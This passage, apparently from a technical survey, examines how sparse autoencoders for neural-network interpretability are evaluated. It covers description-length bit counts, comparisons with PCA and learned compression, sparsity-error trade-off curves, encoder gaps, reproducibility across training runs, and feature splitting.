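Another advantage of the sum of entropies is that dead features, which are never active, add nothing to it. In the other two counts, they make every name longer. For example, Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, trained an SAE with 4,096 features, of which only 50 were ever active. Naming a feature takes 12 bits if all 4,096 are counted, but 5.6 bits if only the 50 active ones are.

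Adding up each feature's entropy separately ignores any tendency of features to occur together, which a joint code could use to save bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept the extra bits because they want each feature to be understandable on its own, a requirement they call independent additivity.

### How precise the strengths need to be

The number of bits per strength, $B$, depends on how much rounding the user can tolerate. Ayonrinde and colleagues find it by rounding the strengths more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance, and then compute the entropies at the coarsest acceptable precision. For SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, about 5 bits per strength were enough. Rounding changed the squared error by about 0.0001, against a tolerance of 0.0150.

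A few bits per strength usually suffice because the SAE's own error is much larger than the rounding error. Rounding a strength to steps of size $\Delta$ adds a squared error of about $\Delta^2/12$. One more bit per strength halves the step and cuts this error to a quarter, but adds $k$ bits per input. When the SAE already misses 7% of the variance, reducing the rounding error far below that has little benefit. Ramirez and Sapiro also found that the rounding error was negligible for image patches at any reasonable step size, so they used one coarse step in all their experiments.

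The 7 bits in the GPT-2 example are an assumption. If 5 were enough there too, the unordered count would fall by 130 bits, to 973. The rounding step is usually the same for every feature, but features can still use different numbers of bits. If a feature has nearly the same strength whenever it is active, its rounded value is predictable and adds almost nothing to the entropy.

The strengths also matter for interpretation. They take up 41% of the 1,103 bits, but a label such as "Arabic script" may explain when a feature is active without explaining how strongly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature that was strongly active on documentation inside Python code and weakly active on all sorts of text. A dictionary may therefore look interpretable even though much of its information is in fine differences of strength that nobody has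 explained.

Quirke and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, making every strength either 0 or 1, so that $B = 0$. Most of their experiments used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, trained on the small language model SmolLM2-135M. The average binary feature was easier to explain than the average ordinary one, but binary dictionaries raised the network's prediction loss more. Some binary features were also active on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, whereas no feature in the ordinary dictionary used for comparison was active on more than 10% of tokens. When the researchers weighted each feature's explainability by how often it was active, the ordinary dictionaries scored slightly better.

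They suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into the very frequent features. This would make sense in terms of bits. In the GPT-2 example, a feature active half the time takes about 40 times as many bits as a typical feature. Removing the strengths frees $kB$ bits, some of which then go to features that are nearly always worth reporting.

The increase in error may depend on how one trains a binary dictionary. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a different training objective, reports no significant difference in reconstruction loss from its baselines.

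### When the dictionary's own cost can be ignored

All these counts leave out the decoder, which the sender transmits only once. In the GPT-2 example, the decoder has $25{,}000 \times 768$, or 19.2 million, numbers, which take 154 million bits at 8 bits each. Spread over a million tokens, that adds 154 bits per token, which is too much to ignore. Over five million tokens, the amount Delisle and Tan used to train their SAEs, it adds 31 bits per token, and over a billion tokens only 0.15. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out because they assume a large dataset.

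More data can also justify a more precise dictionary. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) uses the standard approach of rounding dictionary entries with a step size that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples. Each entry between $-1$ and $1$ then takes $1 + \tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits, or about 16 bits at a billion samples. At that precision, the decoder adds about 0.3 bits per token, which is still negligible.

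This reasoning only holds for a dictionary that stays the same size as the dataset grows. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare their SAE with two extremes. At the dense extreme, there is no SAE and the sender transmits all 768 activation values at 7 bits each, for 5,376 bits per token. The sparse extreme breaks the fixed-size condition, since its dictionary has a separate feature for every possible input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE used sequences of 128 tokens, so identifying one sequence takes $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257$, or 1,999 bits.

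Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the sparse extreme because they multiplied 1,999 by the 7 bits for the strength. Their formula adds the 7 bits, which gives 2,006. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest message of the three, but the sparse extreme comes second instead of last.

Even the 2,006-bit figure favors the SAE too much, because a lookup table only needs entries for inputs that occur. In a dataset of a billion tokens, 30 bits are enough to name any one of them. This message is far shorter than the SAE's, and the reconstruction is as precise as the table's entries. But the table acts as the decoder and needs a new vector for every token. At 7 bits per number, each vector takes 5,376 bits, which brings the total to about 5,406 bits per token, slightly more than sending the activations directly. The decoder's size can be ignored when comparing ordinary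 SAEs on plenty of data, but it is the only part of the count that rules out this kind of memorization.

### Plain compression at the same error

A large reduction in size from the raw activations is weak evidence that sparse features were responsible for it. Wu and Zhu used their SAE to compress messages that two vision-language models exchange as vectors instead of text. They kept four active features per vector and used 16 bits for each feature's index and 16 for its strength, which made the messages 128 times smaller. Average accuracy on seven tasks hardly changed, going from 49.85% to 49.77%.

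However, each message has 1,026 vectors, and nearly all the useful content is in 18 of them. Wu and Zhu point out that sending only those 18 at 16 bits per number would take 18,432 bytes, compared with 16,416 for the sparse code. Most of the 128-fold saving may therefore have nothing to do with sparse coding. Wu and Zhu had not tested whether the receiver could rebuild the message from the 18 vectors, or compared the SAE with ordinary compressors at the same rate.

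The GPT-2 example has a similar problem. The SAE explains 93% of the variance, while the dense baseline is close to exact, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. For a fair comparison, the plain code should be allowed to leave 7% of the variance unexplained too. If the 768 numbers were independent Gaussians with equal variances, the best code would need

$$768 \times \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.07} \approx 1{,}473 \text{ bits}$$

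The SAE's 1,103 bits would be about a quarter less. But equal variances are the worst case for a compressor. Activation values are correlated, so a few directions hold much more of the variance than others. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a set of uncorrelated directions, starting with the one that has the most variance. If direction $j$ has variance $\sigma_j^2$, the best code for Gaussian data takes

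$$R(\delta) = \sum_j \max\!\Big(0,\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\theta}\Big), \qquad \sum_j \min(\theta, \sigma_j^2) = \delta$$

where $\theta$ is the error allowed in each direction. A direction with variance below $\theta$ gets no bits. Fel and colleagues use a smoother version, $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma^2/\delta)$ per direction, which gives slightly higher figures (1,511 bits instead of 1,473 in the equal-variance case).

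Delisle and Tan report that one direction holds about 97% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2 small. If the 93% in the example were measured on activations like these, a plain code could reach it by encoding only that direction, using about 2.3 bits. The comparison is meaningful only if the error is calculated without the dominant direction.

Delisle and Tan measured the error this way for an SAE with 3,072 features, 64 of them active, and for two versions of PCA with 64 coefficients. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 directions for every token, and adaptive PCA picks the 64 largest coefficients for each token. The SAE had much lower error than either, but the comparison matched the number of coefficients, not the number of bits. The table also gives the size of each code in bits, assuming 7 bits per magnitude, a sign bit for each PCA coefficient, and one extra PCA coefficient for the dominant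 direction.

| Code | Bits per token | Variance left unexplained, outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed PCA | 520 | 54% |
| Adaptive PCA | 833 | 36% |
| SAE | 892 | 14% |

The SAE still looks good here, since it more than halves the unexplained variance of adaptive PCA with about 60 extra bits. But these PCA codes allocate their bits badly, using eight for each of a few coefficients and none for hundreds of others. The formula above would spread the bits over many directions, as *Query Independent Variable Rate Visual Token Coding* (2026) does when compressing vectors that represent parts of an image. With 256 bits for a vector of 512 coefficients, its code sends 153 of them, at fewer than two bits each on average. With 1,024 bits, it sends all 512.

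Delisle and Tan's figures are enough to estimate how many bits such a code would need for GPT-2. Of the variance outside the dominant direction, the next 64 directions hold 46% and the other 703 hold 54%. In the worst case, the variance is spread evenly within each group. The best Gaussian code would then need about 897 bits to leave 14% of the variance unexplained, plus about 8 bits for the dominant direction. The total, about 905 bits, is almost the same as the SAE's.

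Both totals could be lower. The variance is surely uneven within the two groups, and accounting for that would lower the plain code's total. Accounting for uneven feature frequencies and storing strengths less precisely would lower the SAE's. But simple rounding, instead of the best possible code, could add nearly 200 bits to the plain total. From these numbers, it isn't clear that the SAE compresses GPT-2's activations any better than a method that uses only their variances and correlations.

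### GPT-2 in 150 bits per token

If the aim is to preserve predictions and the network can change, the rate can be far lower. de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, studied how to split a language model between two devices, where one device sends its activations to the other. They used the GPT-2 small architecture and split it after the third of its 12 blocks. Uncompressed, the 768 activation values take 12,288 bits per token at 16 bits each. Their code reached the same perplexity (the exponential of the prediction loss in nats) with about 150 bits per token.

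The method rounds the activations to whole numbers and uses a small transformer to summarize them in 24 numbers per token. A second network uses the summaries of the current and earlier tokens to predict how likely each rounded activation is. The better the prediction, the fewer bits the activation takes. The 150 bits include about 32 for the summary.

This is about a seventh of the 1,103 bits for the SAE, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The SAE's error is squared error on the activations of an ordinary GPT-2. De Andrade and colleagues measured only prediction loss, and they trained the language model from scratch with a penalty on the rate, so the model could learn to produce activations that are easy to compress. Their split is also at an earlier layer. Their method needed 356 bits after block 6 and 433 after block 9, both with slightly higher perplexity.

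They also tried two general-purpose file compressors, Deflate (used in ZIP files) and Zstandard, on the activations of a GPT-2 trained without the penalty. On a CPU, these saved only 3–4%. Both are weak baselines because they allow no error beyond the initial rounding and mostly look for repeated strings of bytes. Still, the results don't show that an ordinary GPT-2's activations contain only 150 bits of useful information per token.

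Equal perplexity doesn't guarantee equal performance on a specific task either. At 156 bits, the compressed model had very slightly better perplexity than the uncompressed one, but accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of understanding longer passages, fell from 29.6% to 27.1%.

### What a low rate says about interpretability

The 150-bit code is also no easier to understand than the original activations. The receiver gets 768 numbers per token, and nothing in the training encourages any of them to stand for a single concept. The rate is low because a neural network predicts the numbers well, and understanding the code would mean understanding that network too.

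If the receiver has a copy of GPT-2, sending the text takes even fewer bits. The uncompressed model above has a perplexity of 20.7, so coding the text with the model's own predictions takes about 4.4 bits per token. This beats any SAE on both rate and distortion, but it reveals nothing about how the network represents the text.

A low rate can still be informative when the code must be a sparse sum of dictionary vectors. Gaussian data are the worst case for compression, so an SAE that needs fewer bits than the Gaussian formula at the same error must have captured further structure in the activations. An SAE that needs more bits hasn't shown this, though its features may be worth the extra bits if people can understand them.

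Even if a dictionary beats the Gaussian formula, it may not have divided this structure into the right concepts. In the earlier example with ten independent concepts, the dictionary of separate concepts had the same rate as the dictionary of all their combinations.

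## Drawing and reading the trade-off curve between sparsity and error

A trained SAE has one rate and one error. If one SAE has a lower rate but a higher error than another, these numbers alone don't show which design is better. Researchers therefore train each design at several levels of sparsity and compare the resulting curves.

### How to draw the curve

The usual procedure, as in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), is to fix the width, train SAEs with a range of values for the penalty $\lambda$ (or for $k$ in a TopK SAE), and plot each SAE's error against its L0. The language model, layer, training data and training budget should be the same for every design.

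The plot has to use the measured L0, because the same penalty can produce different levels of sparsity. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on different amounts of data. One trained on 5 million tokens had an L0 of about 1,400, while its counterpart trained on 500 million had an L0 of about 1,290.

Each point also needs several runs from different random starts. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) trained seven kinds of sparse dictionary three times each. On Pythia-160M, a TopK SAE with 12,288 features, 32 of them active, explained 92% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs. A TopK SAE a quarter as wide explained 2 points less on average, so with a single run of each, the narrower one could easily have scored higher.

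Training a separate SAE for each sparsity level takes a lot of compute. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reduces this by training a single SAE to work with any number of active features up to 128. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat separately trained SAEs at every sparsity level tested.

The user can then plot the same points against bits. If all the SAEs have the same width and the user counts bits from L0 and width alone, this stretches the horizontal axis but leaves the order of the points unchanged. The order can change when the count uses the actual feature frequencies, since two SAEs with the same L0 may spread their activity differently across features.

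### Dominance and crossing curves

One SAE dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features on GPT-2 small, each with a different way of computing the feature strengths:

| Method | L0 | Unexplained variance |
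|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE encoder | 35.7 | 6.1% |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 31.1 | 5.5% |
| Iterative search for each input | 18.6 | 7.0% |

The encoder with a hidden layer dominates the ordinary one. The iterative search uses about half as many features as the ordinary encoder but has a larger error, so neither dominates. (Its L0 also depends on treating strengths below 0.00001 as zero.)

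The curves for two designs can cross, so that one design is better at low L0 and the other at high L0. Choi and colleagues' results include an example, in which they compare a ReLU SAE with their own method, ConSDL, which has no trained encoder and instead searches for good feature strengths on each input. With 3,072 features on Pythia-160M, ConSDL explained 88% of the variance at an L0 of 34, while the ReLU SAE explained 84% at 31. At higher L0, the ReLU SAE was ahead, with 90% at 126 against 86% at 119 for ConSDL. On this measure, ConSDL is the better choice at about 30 active features per token, and the ReLU SAE is better at about 120.

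Oddly, ConSDL did worse with more features. This may be because Choi and colleagues changed other settings besides the sparsity penalty between these points, including the number of steps spent refining the strengths, which fell from 13 to 4. The 119-feature version isn't on ConSDL's frontier, because the 34-feature version is both sparser and more accurate.

### Summarizing the gap between two curves

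Video engineers often reduce the gap between two curves to one number, the Bjøntegaard delta rate. SAE studies don't seem to use it, but it is easy to borrow. *Beyond Bjøntegaard* (2022) gives the steps: take the logarithm of each rate, draw a smooth curve through each codec's points, and average the difference over the range of quality that both curves cover. If $r_A(q)$ and $r_B(q)$ are the rates that designs A and B need for quality $q$, the result is

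$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{q_1-q_0}\int_{q_0}^{q_1}\ln\frac{r_B(q)}{r_A(q)}\,dq\right)-1$$

A value of $-0.2$ means B needs 20% less rate on average. The logarithm keeps the high-rate end of the curve from dominating the average.

Choi and colleagues, for example, compared ReLU and TopK SAEs with 3,072 features on GPT-2. The ReLU SAE explained 89% of the variance with 68 active features and 91% with 134, while the TopK SAE explained 89% with 32 and 92% with 64. Straight-line interpolation between these points gives $-0.58$, so TopK needs 58% fewer active features on average over the range where the two curves overlap, from 89% to 91%. On Pythia-160M, the ReLU and TopK curves overlap only at 90%, so there is no range to average over.

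*LIC-Audit* (2026), which checks published comparisons of image compressors, gives no score to a curve that doesn't cover the full range, rather than extending it beyond its measured points. It also reports that separately released runs of the same reference compressor differed by up to 3.56 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points may not reflect a real difference.

An average can also hide the fact that the curves cross. If B needs half of A's rate over one half of the range and twice A's rate over the other half, the average is exactly zero. *The Bjøntegaard Bible* (2023) notes that researchers, including its own authors, adopted the measure for other kinds of data without checking its accuracy there. For SAEs, it seems safest to report the measure alongside the curves.

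### The standard test for new designs

The frontier became the standard test in 2024, when TopK SAEs and several other new designs appeared within months of each other. Gated SAEs separate the decision to activate a feature from the estimate of its strength. JumpReLU SAEs give each feature a learned threshold and leave strengths above it unchanged. BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number of active features over a batch, so some inputs can use more than others. In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU SAEs matched or beat TopK and Gated SAEs at each sparsity level on Gemma 2 9B. That October, *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) called a frontier of L0, squared error and interpretability the most common way to evaluate new designs.

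A recent example is the Rational SAE, first released in June 2026. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replace the encoder's fixed activation function with a ratio of two polynomials, whose shape is learned in training. This adds only 20 numbers to the SAE. They start from an existing SAE and fine-tune it while holding L0 nearly constant. Since extra training could lower the error by itself, they also fine-tuned each SAE with the activation function frozen. These are their results for SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M:

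| Starting SAE | L0 | Squared error (×100): original → frozen → rational | Rise in loss: original → frozen → rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 → 2.54 → 1.69 | 0.404 → 0.358 → 0.187 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 → 1.33 → 1.31 | 0.116 → 0.118 → 0.116 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 → 1.29 → 1.24 | 0.125 → 0.120 → 0.105 |

The gain is large for ReLU, where it comes mostly from the new activation function, and small for the other two. The learned function has a smooth jump at zero, much like the one built into JumpReLU, so most of the improvement may come from correcting a known weakness of ReLU SAEs.

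Across 51 starting SAEs on Pythia-160M, the rational version lowered squared error in 47 cases, tied in three and raised it in one. Counting squared error, the rise in loss and loss recovered separately, it did better in 116 of 153 comparisons, tied in 26 and did worse in 11. Those 11 were all at an L0 of 40 or less. The relative gains were largest at high L0. For TopK SAEs with 4,096 features, the reduction in squared error grew from 0.6% at an L0 of about 20 to 13.3% at about 640.

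Converting these points to bits makes the gains at high L0 look less useful. Identifying which 640 of 4,096 features are active and giving their strengths at 7 bits each takes about 7,000 bits. Sending all 768 activation values directly, at 7 bits plus a sign, takes 6,144 bits, so the SAE doesn't compress the activations at that L0.

Yin and colleagues ran each fine-tuning three times, but always started from the same trained SAE, so the small spread they report doesn't show how much the gain would vary if that SAE were retrained. They don't claim that the features became easier to interpret.

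### Wider dictionaries

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) describes changing the activation function and adding more features as the two main ways to improve the frontier. A wider dictionary can have a more specialized vector for each situation, so it usually needs fewer active vectors at a time. Careful comparisons hold width fixed because a plot that mixes widths can make a design look better when it only has more features.

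More width doesn't always help, though. Choi and colleagues' widest ReLU SAE on GPT-2 had 12,288 features, but 7,243 of them were dead. It explained 86% of the variance with 30 active features, while an SAE a quarter as wide explained 87% with 31.

Plotting error against bits accounts for the extra width, because doubling the width adds about one bit for each active feature. The table shows the bits for some of Choi and colleagues' SAEs, using the unordered count and 7 bits per strength.

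| SAE | Width | L0 | Variance explained | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, GPT-2 | 3,072 | 32 | 89% | 477 |
| TopK, GPT-2 | 6,144 | 32 | 91% | 509 |
| TopK, GPT-2 | 12,288 | 32 | 92% | 541 |
| ReLU, Pythia-160M | 6,144 | 34 | 86% | 538 |
| ReLU, Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 33 | 86% | 557 |

The two ReLU SAEs rank differently by L0 and by bits. The wider one explains the same variance with one fewer feature, but it needs 19 more bits. The difference is small enough that rounding in the published figures could reverse it.

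For TopK, the order stays the same. With 541 bits, the narrowest SAE could use about 37 active features, which would raise its variance explained to roughly 89.6%, still below the widest SAE's 92%. To use the same number of bits at this sparsity, an SAE that is twice as wide has to reach the same error with about 7% fewer active features, and the TopK SAEs achieved a much larger reduction.

Counting in bits therefore corrects for width, but only mildly. It would flag an SAE that doubled its width for almost no gain, but not one that stored combinations of concepts, as the Lookup dictionary does.

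### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

A point on the curve reflects both the dictionary and the encoder that chooses features from it, so a good dictionary with a poor encoder can look like a poor dictionary. The amortization gap is the loss from using a quick, trained encoder instead of finding the best code for each input.

To see how it arises, take three dictionary vectors:

$$d_1=(1,0,0),\quad d_2=(0,1,0),\quad d_3=(0.6,\,0.6,\,0.53)$$

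The activation is $(1, 0.5, 0)$, which equals $d_1 + 0.5\,d_2$. Suppose the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its vector with the activation. The scores are 1 for $d_1$, 0.5 for $d_2$ and 0.9 for $d_3$, so a TopK encoder with $k=2$ wrongly picks $d_1$ and $d_3$. Matching pursuit, an older method, picks one feature at a time. It picks $d_1$, subtracts it, and scores the features against the remainder, $(0, 0.5, 0)$. $d_2$ then scores 0.5 and $d_3$ only 0.3, so it picks $d_2$, which completes the correct pair.

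A trained encoder could avoid this mistake with different weights, because here there are only as many features as dimensions. An SAE encoder computes one weighted sum per feature and applies a simple function to it. O'Neill and colleagues study sparse inputs with two or more features active at once, and prove that no such encoder can recover every code when there are more features than dimensions, even where a slower method could.

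Choi and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They trained SAEs with 3,072 features, kept the dictionaries fixed, and replaced the encoders' strengths with ones optimized for each input:

| SAE | Similarity to true dictionary | Variance explained, own encoder | Variance explained, optimized strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.983 | 66% | 89% |
| TopK | 0.982 | 81% | 92% |

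The two dictionaries are equally close to the true one, although TopK's looks much better on the usual plot. Most of the difference came from the encoders. Optimizing the strengths couldn't make up for a bad dictionary, however. In a harder setting with 12,288 true features, the ReLU SAE's dictionary was far from the true one, and optimizing the strengths changed its variance explained from 27% to 25%.

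One can find out whether the encoder or the dictionary is responsible by drawing each curve twice, once with the SAE's own encoder and once with the same search method for all the dictionaries. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* used gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, to trace a whole curve from a single trained decoder. The curve drawn with the SAE's own encoder is still the relevant one for someone who plans to use that encoder. As *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) notes, wrong feature strengths lead to wrong interpretations even if the reconstruction is accurate.

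A common argument for simple encoders is that a more powerful one might find features that the language model doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues tested a related worry, that such features would be harder to interpret. In an automated interpretability test on their GPT-2 dictionaries, the features from the encoder with a hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. The more powerful encoder's features were therefore not harder to interpret in this test, but the language model may still not use them.

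### Whether training again gives the same features

The curve also doesn't show whether a second training run would find the same features. To measure this, Choi and colleagues matched the features of two runs one to one, by the similarity of their dictionary vectors. For each pair, they then calculated the correlation between the two features' strengths over the same inputs. The average, called the mean coefficient correlation (MCC), is close to 1 if the runs agree.

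On Pythia-160M, with 3,072 features and an L0 near 32, they compared a ReLU SAE with an SAE that uses matching pursuit as its encoder:

| SAE | Variance explained | Similarity of dictionary vectors across runs | MCC across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 96% | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| ReLU | 84% | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The matching-pursuit SAE is far better on the frontier but far less reproducible. Its dictionary vectors are fairly similar from run to run, but the runs use them differently. Duplicates may be part of the reason, since 874 of its features were near-copies of others. If two vectors are nearly identical, one run may mainly use the first and another run the second.

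A dictionary with lower error can also be more reproducible. On activations from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, a TopK SAE explained more variance than a ReLU SAE (93% against 89%) and had higher reproducibility, measured by MCC (0.77 against 0.68). But when Choi and colleagues made the TopK dictionary four times as wide, its variance explained rose by one point, to 94%, and its MCC fell to 0.38. The frontier shows this change as a small improvement because it plots only sparsity and error.

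Training on more data can help reproducibility after it has stopped helping reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The reconstructions were close to the reference with far less data, but only 2.2% of the features had a close match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 28.9% after 50 million. A 100% match isn't realistic, since two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts also learn partly different features.

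A similarity score also needs a baseline, because some vectors in two large random dictionaries will resemble each other by chance. With 3,072 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given vector has an average cosine similarity of about 0.13. Both SAEs in the table score far above that. But *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that in some runs with limited compute, the reconstruction error seemed to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

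## Choosing width and sparsity by minimum description length

A trade-off curve still leaves many SAEs to choose from, because each point on it is the best at its own sparsity. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed choosing the SAE with the shortest description within a set tolerance, which would determine both width and sparsity at once.

### A forerunner for images

The idea is older than SAEs. In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, Ramirez and Sapiro used it to decide how many vectors a dictionary for image patches should have. They counted everything a receiver needs to rebuild the image exactly:

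$$L(\text{error} \mid \text{coefficients}, D) + L(\text{coefficients} \mid D) + L(D)$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary and the coefficients are the strengths of its vectors in each patch. Because the message includes the error, the user doesn't have to choose a tolerance. A small dictionary leaves a lot of error to send, while a large one takes many bits to send, so the best size should be somewhere in between.

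One of their algorithms starts with an empty dictionary and adds vectors one at a time. Each new vector begins as the main direction of the remaining error, and the algorithm then retrains the whole dictionary. It stops when another vector would make the total longer. A second algorithm works backwards, starting from a large dictionary and removing the least used vectors. They tried both on a standard test photograph of boats, which takes 8 bits per pixel uncompressed:

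| Method | Vectors kept | Bits per pixel | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing vectors | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 s |
| Adding vectors, full retraining | 34 | 5.19 | 800 s |
| Adding vectors, brief retraining | 20 | 5.22 | 150 s |

The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many vectors as the smallest, but the description lengths differ by less than 2%. These results come from different searches, so they don't lie on a single curve, but they suggest that the minimum is very flat and that a small change in how one counts bits could greatly change the chosen size.

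This matters little for some uses. Ramirez and Sapiro also removed noise from photographs with dictionaries chosen this way, and came within 0.3 to 0.6 decibels of a hand-tuned method on one test image. It matters more for interpretability because 20 features and 170 features would be very different explanations of the same data.

### The rule for SAEs

Ayonrinde and colleagues don't code the error. They set a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and define

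$$\mathrm{MDL}_\varepsilon(x) = \min\,\{\,\mathrm{DL}(\text{SAE}) \;:\; \mathrm{Loss}(x,\hat{x}) < \varepsilon\,\}$$

where DL is the description length. An SAE that reaches this minimum is called $\varepsilon$-MDL-optimal. To find it:

1. Choose $\varepsilon$, either for the squared error or for the network's prediction loss.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and sparsity levels that meet the tolerance. If the dataset is small, measure the error on held-out data.
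3. Round the feature strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Add up the entropies of the rounded features.
5. Pick the SAE with the smallest total.

The main argument for this rule is that L0 has no sensible minimum, since widening the dictionary can lower it to 1, where the SAE is a lookup table. Description length should have a sensible minimum, because at some point the extra bits needed to identify each feature outweigh the bits saved by a lower L0. Under this rule, sparsity is desirable only as long as it shortens the description, which it usually does.

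Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, put this in terms from the philosophy of science. They distinguish parsimony, which counts the entities in an explanation, from conciseness, which counts the bits needed to state it. L0 measures parsimony, which has the drawback of counting a complicated entity the same as a simple one. They credit the switch to conciseness with avoiding undesired feature splitting in SAEs, giving a principled choice of width, and making the explanation of an activation unique. Ayonrinde is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment, and each of these benefits depends on assumptions that may not hold in language models.

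### Independent additivity

A short description isn't necessarily readable. A decoder that combined features in complicated, nonlinear ways might compress activations further, but the meaning of one feature could then depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement, independent additivity. If $e$ is the explanation of a set of active features $z_i$, then

$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

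A person can understand each feature alone, and the explanation of several features is their separate explanations combined. Combining text labels means listing them, so "French" and "law" become "French, law".

The argument rests on how much people can study. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, and nobody can study them all, let alone larger combinations. People also interpret features one at a time. They look at the texts on which a feature is most active, or change its strength and see what the network does, usually without controlling for the other features.

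This requirement is why the features' entropies are added up separately, even though a joint code would be shorter. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow one exception, a tree in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. They argue that people can still understand each tree as a unit.

An ordinary SAE decoder adds feature vectors together, but whether their meanings also add up is an empirical question. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding adjectives to nouns, mainly using an SAE for the small language model Gemma 3 270M. If meanings add up, "yellow shovel" should activate the features for "shovel" and some more for "yellow". They built 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each and compared the features active on the noun. Some features that were active on the bare noun became inactive when adjectives were added. They conclude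 that, outside idealized settings, features don't compose in this simple way.

Part of the failure may come from the language model, which may represent "shovel" differently after "yellow". A TopK SAE can't pass this test, because a newly active feature always pushes out another. In synthetic data with known features, Bolik and colleagues found that sufficiently wide SAEs did behave additively.

Interventions give more reason for doubt. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that steering with a single SAE feature, which means changing its strength to influence the network, generally affected many concepts, even though each feature's activity corresponded to at most one concept. So a label that accurately describes when a feature is active may not predict what changing the feature will do.

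Clarke found in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* that features in GPT-2 small are often active in clusters, but that people can still interpret most of them individually. Although this supports reading features separately, the features are statistically dependent, so encoding them as separate messages wastes bits, and the waste can determine which dictionary the rule picks.

### Fragments, strokes and whole digits

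Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the rule on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on it and looked for combinations of width and L0 that gave a squared error of 0.0150 on test images, with about 5 bits for each feature strength.

At high L0, the dictionaries were narrow and the description length rose linearly with L0, because most of the bits encoded feature strengths. The features were small fragments that could belong to many digits or, at the densest settings, diffuse patterns like PCA components. At low L0, the dictionaries were wide, identifying the active features took many bits, and the features looked like entire digits from the dataset. The description was shortest in between, where the features resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

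This result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to break down handwriting, and the bit count includes nothing specific to strokes. Researchers had already found similar minima on synthetic data. But the evidence is limited to one simple dataset at one tolerance, and the researchers judged the features by looking at a sample. They didn't test whether people could predict or use the stroke features better than the others.

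Leaving out the decoder is also questionable here. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 1,000 dictionary vectors at 8 bits per number take about 6.3 million bits. That averages 105 bits for each of the 60,000 training images, about as many as seven more active features would take. Including the decoder would therefore move the minimum toward narrower dictionaries, possibly by enough to change which features look best.

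Evaluating on held-out images partly substituted for the decoder term. A dictionary that memorizes its training images reconstructs new ones badly, so it fails the tolerance even if its size adds nothing to the description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues had to stop training their widest SAEs early to prevent overfitting, which left the whole-digit features looking noisy. They also noticed that the number of dead features began to rise at about the same width as the description length. If that holds more generally, counting dead features would be an easy way to find the right width, but they didn't test it systematically.

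### When splitting a feature saves bits

Larger dictionaries often replace one feature with several narrower ones. This can be useful, as when a feature for mathematical terminology splits into separate features for quantifiers and category theory. It can also be unhelpful. Bricken and colleagues found dozens of features that all represented the letter P in different contexts. L0 doesn't distinguish useful splits from unhelpful ones and may improve with both.

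Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate unwanted feature splitting with two on/off concepts, A and B. An SAE can have one feature for each concept and activate both when the concepts occur together. Or it can have three features, "A only", "B only" and "both", of which at most one is active. The reconstructions are identical, but the split version always has a lower L0 because it activates one feature instead of two when A and B occur together.

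Suppose each concept occurs on a tenth of inputs. The unsplit dictionary then takes $2H(0.1) = 0.938$ bits per input. If the concepts are independent, they coincide on 1% of inputs, and the split dictionary takes

$$2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 \text{ bits}$$

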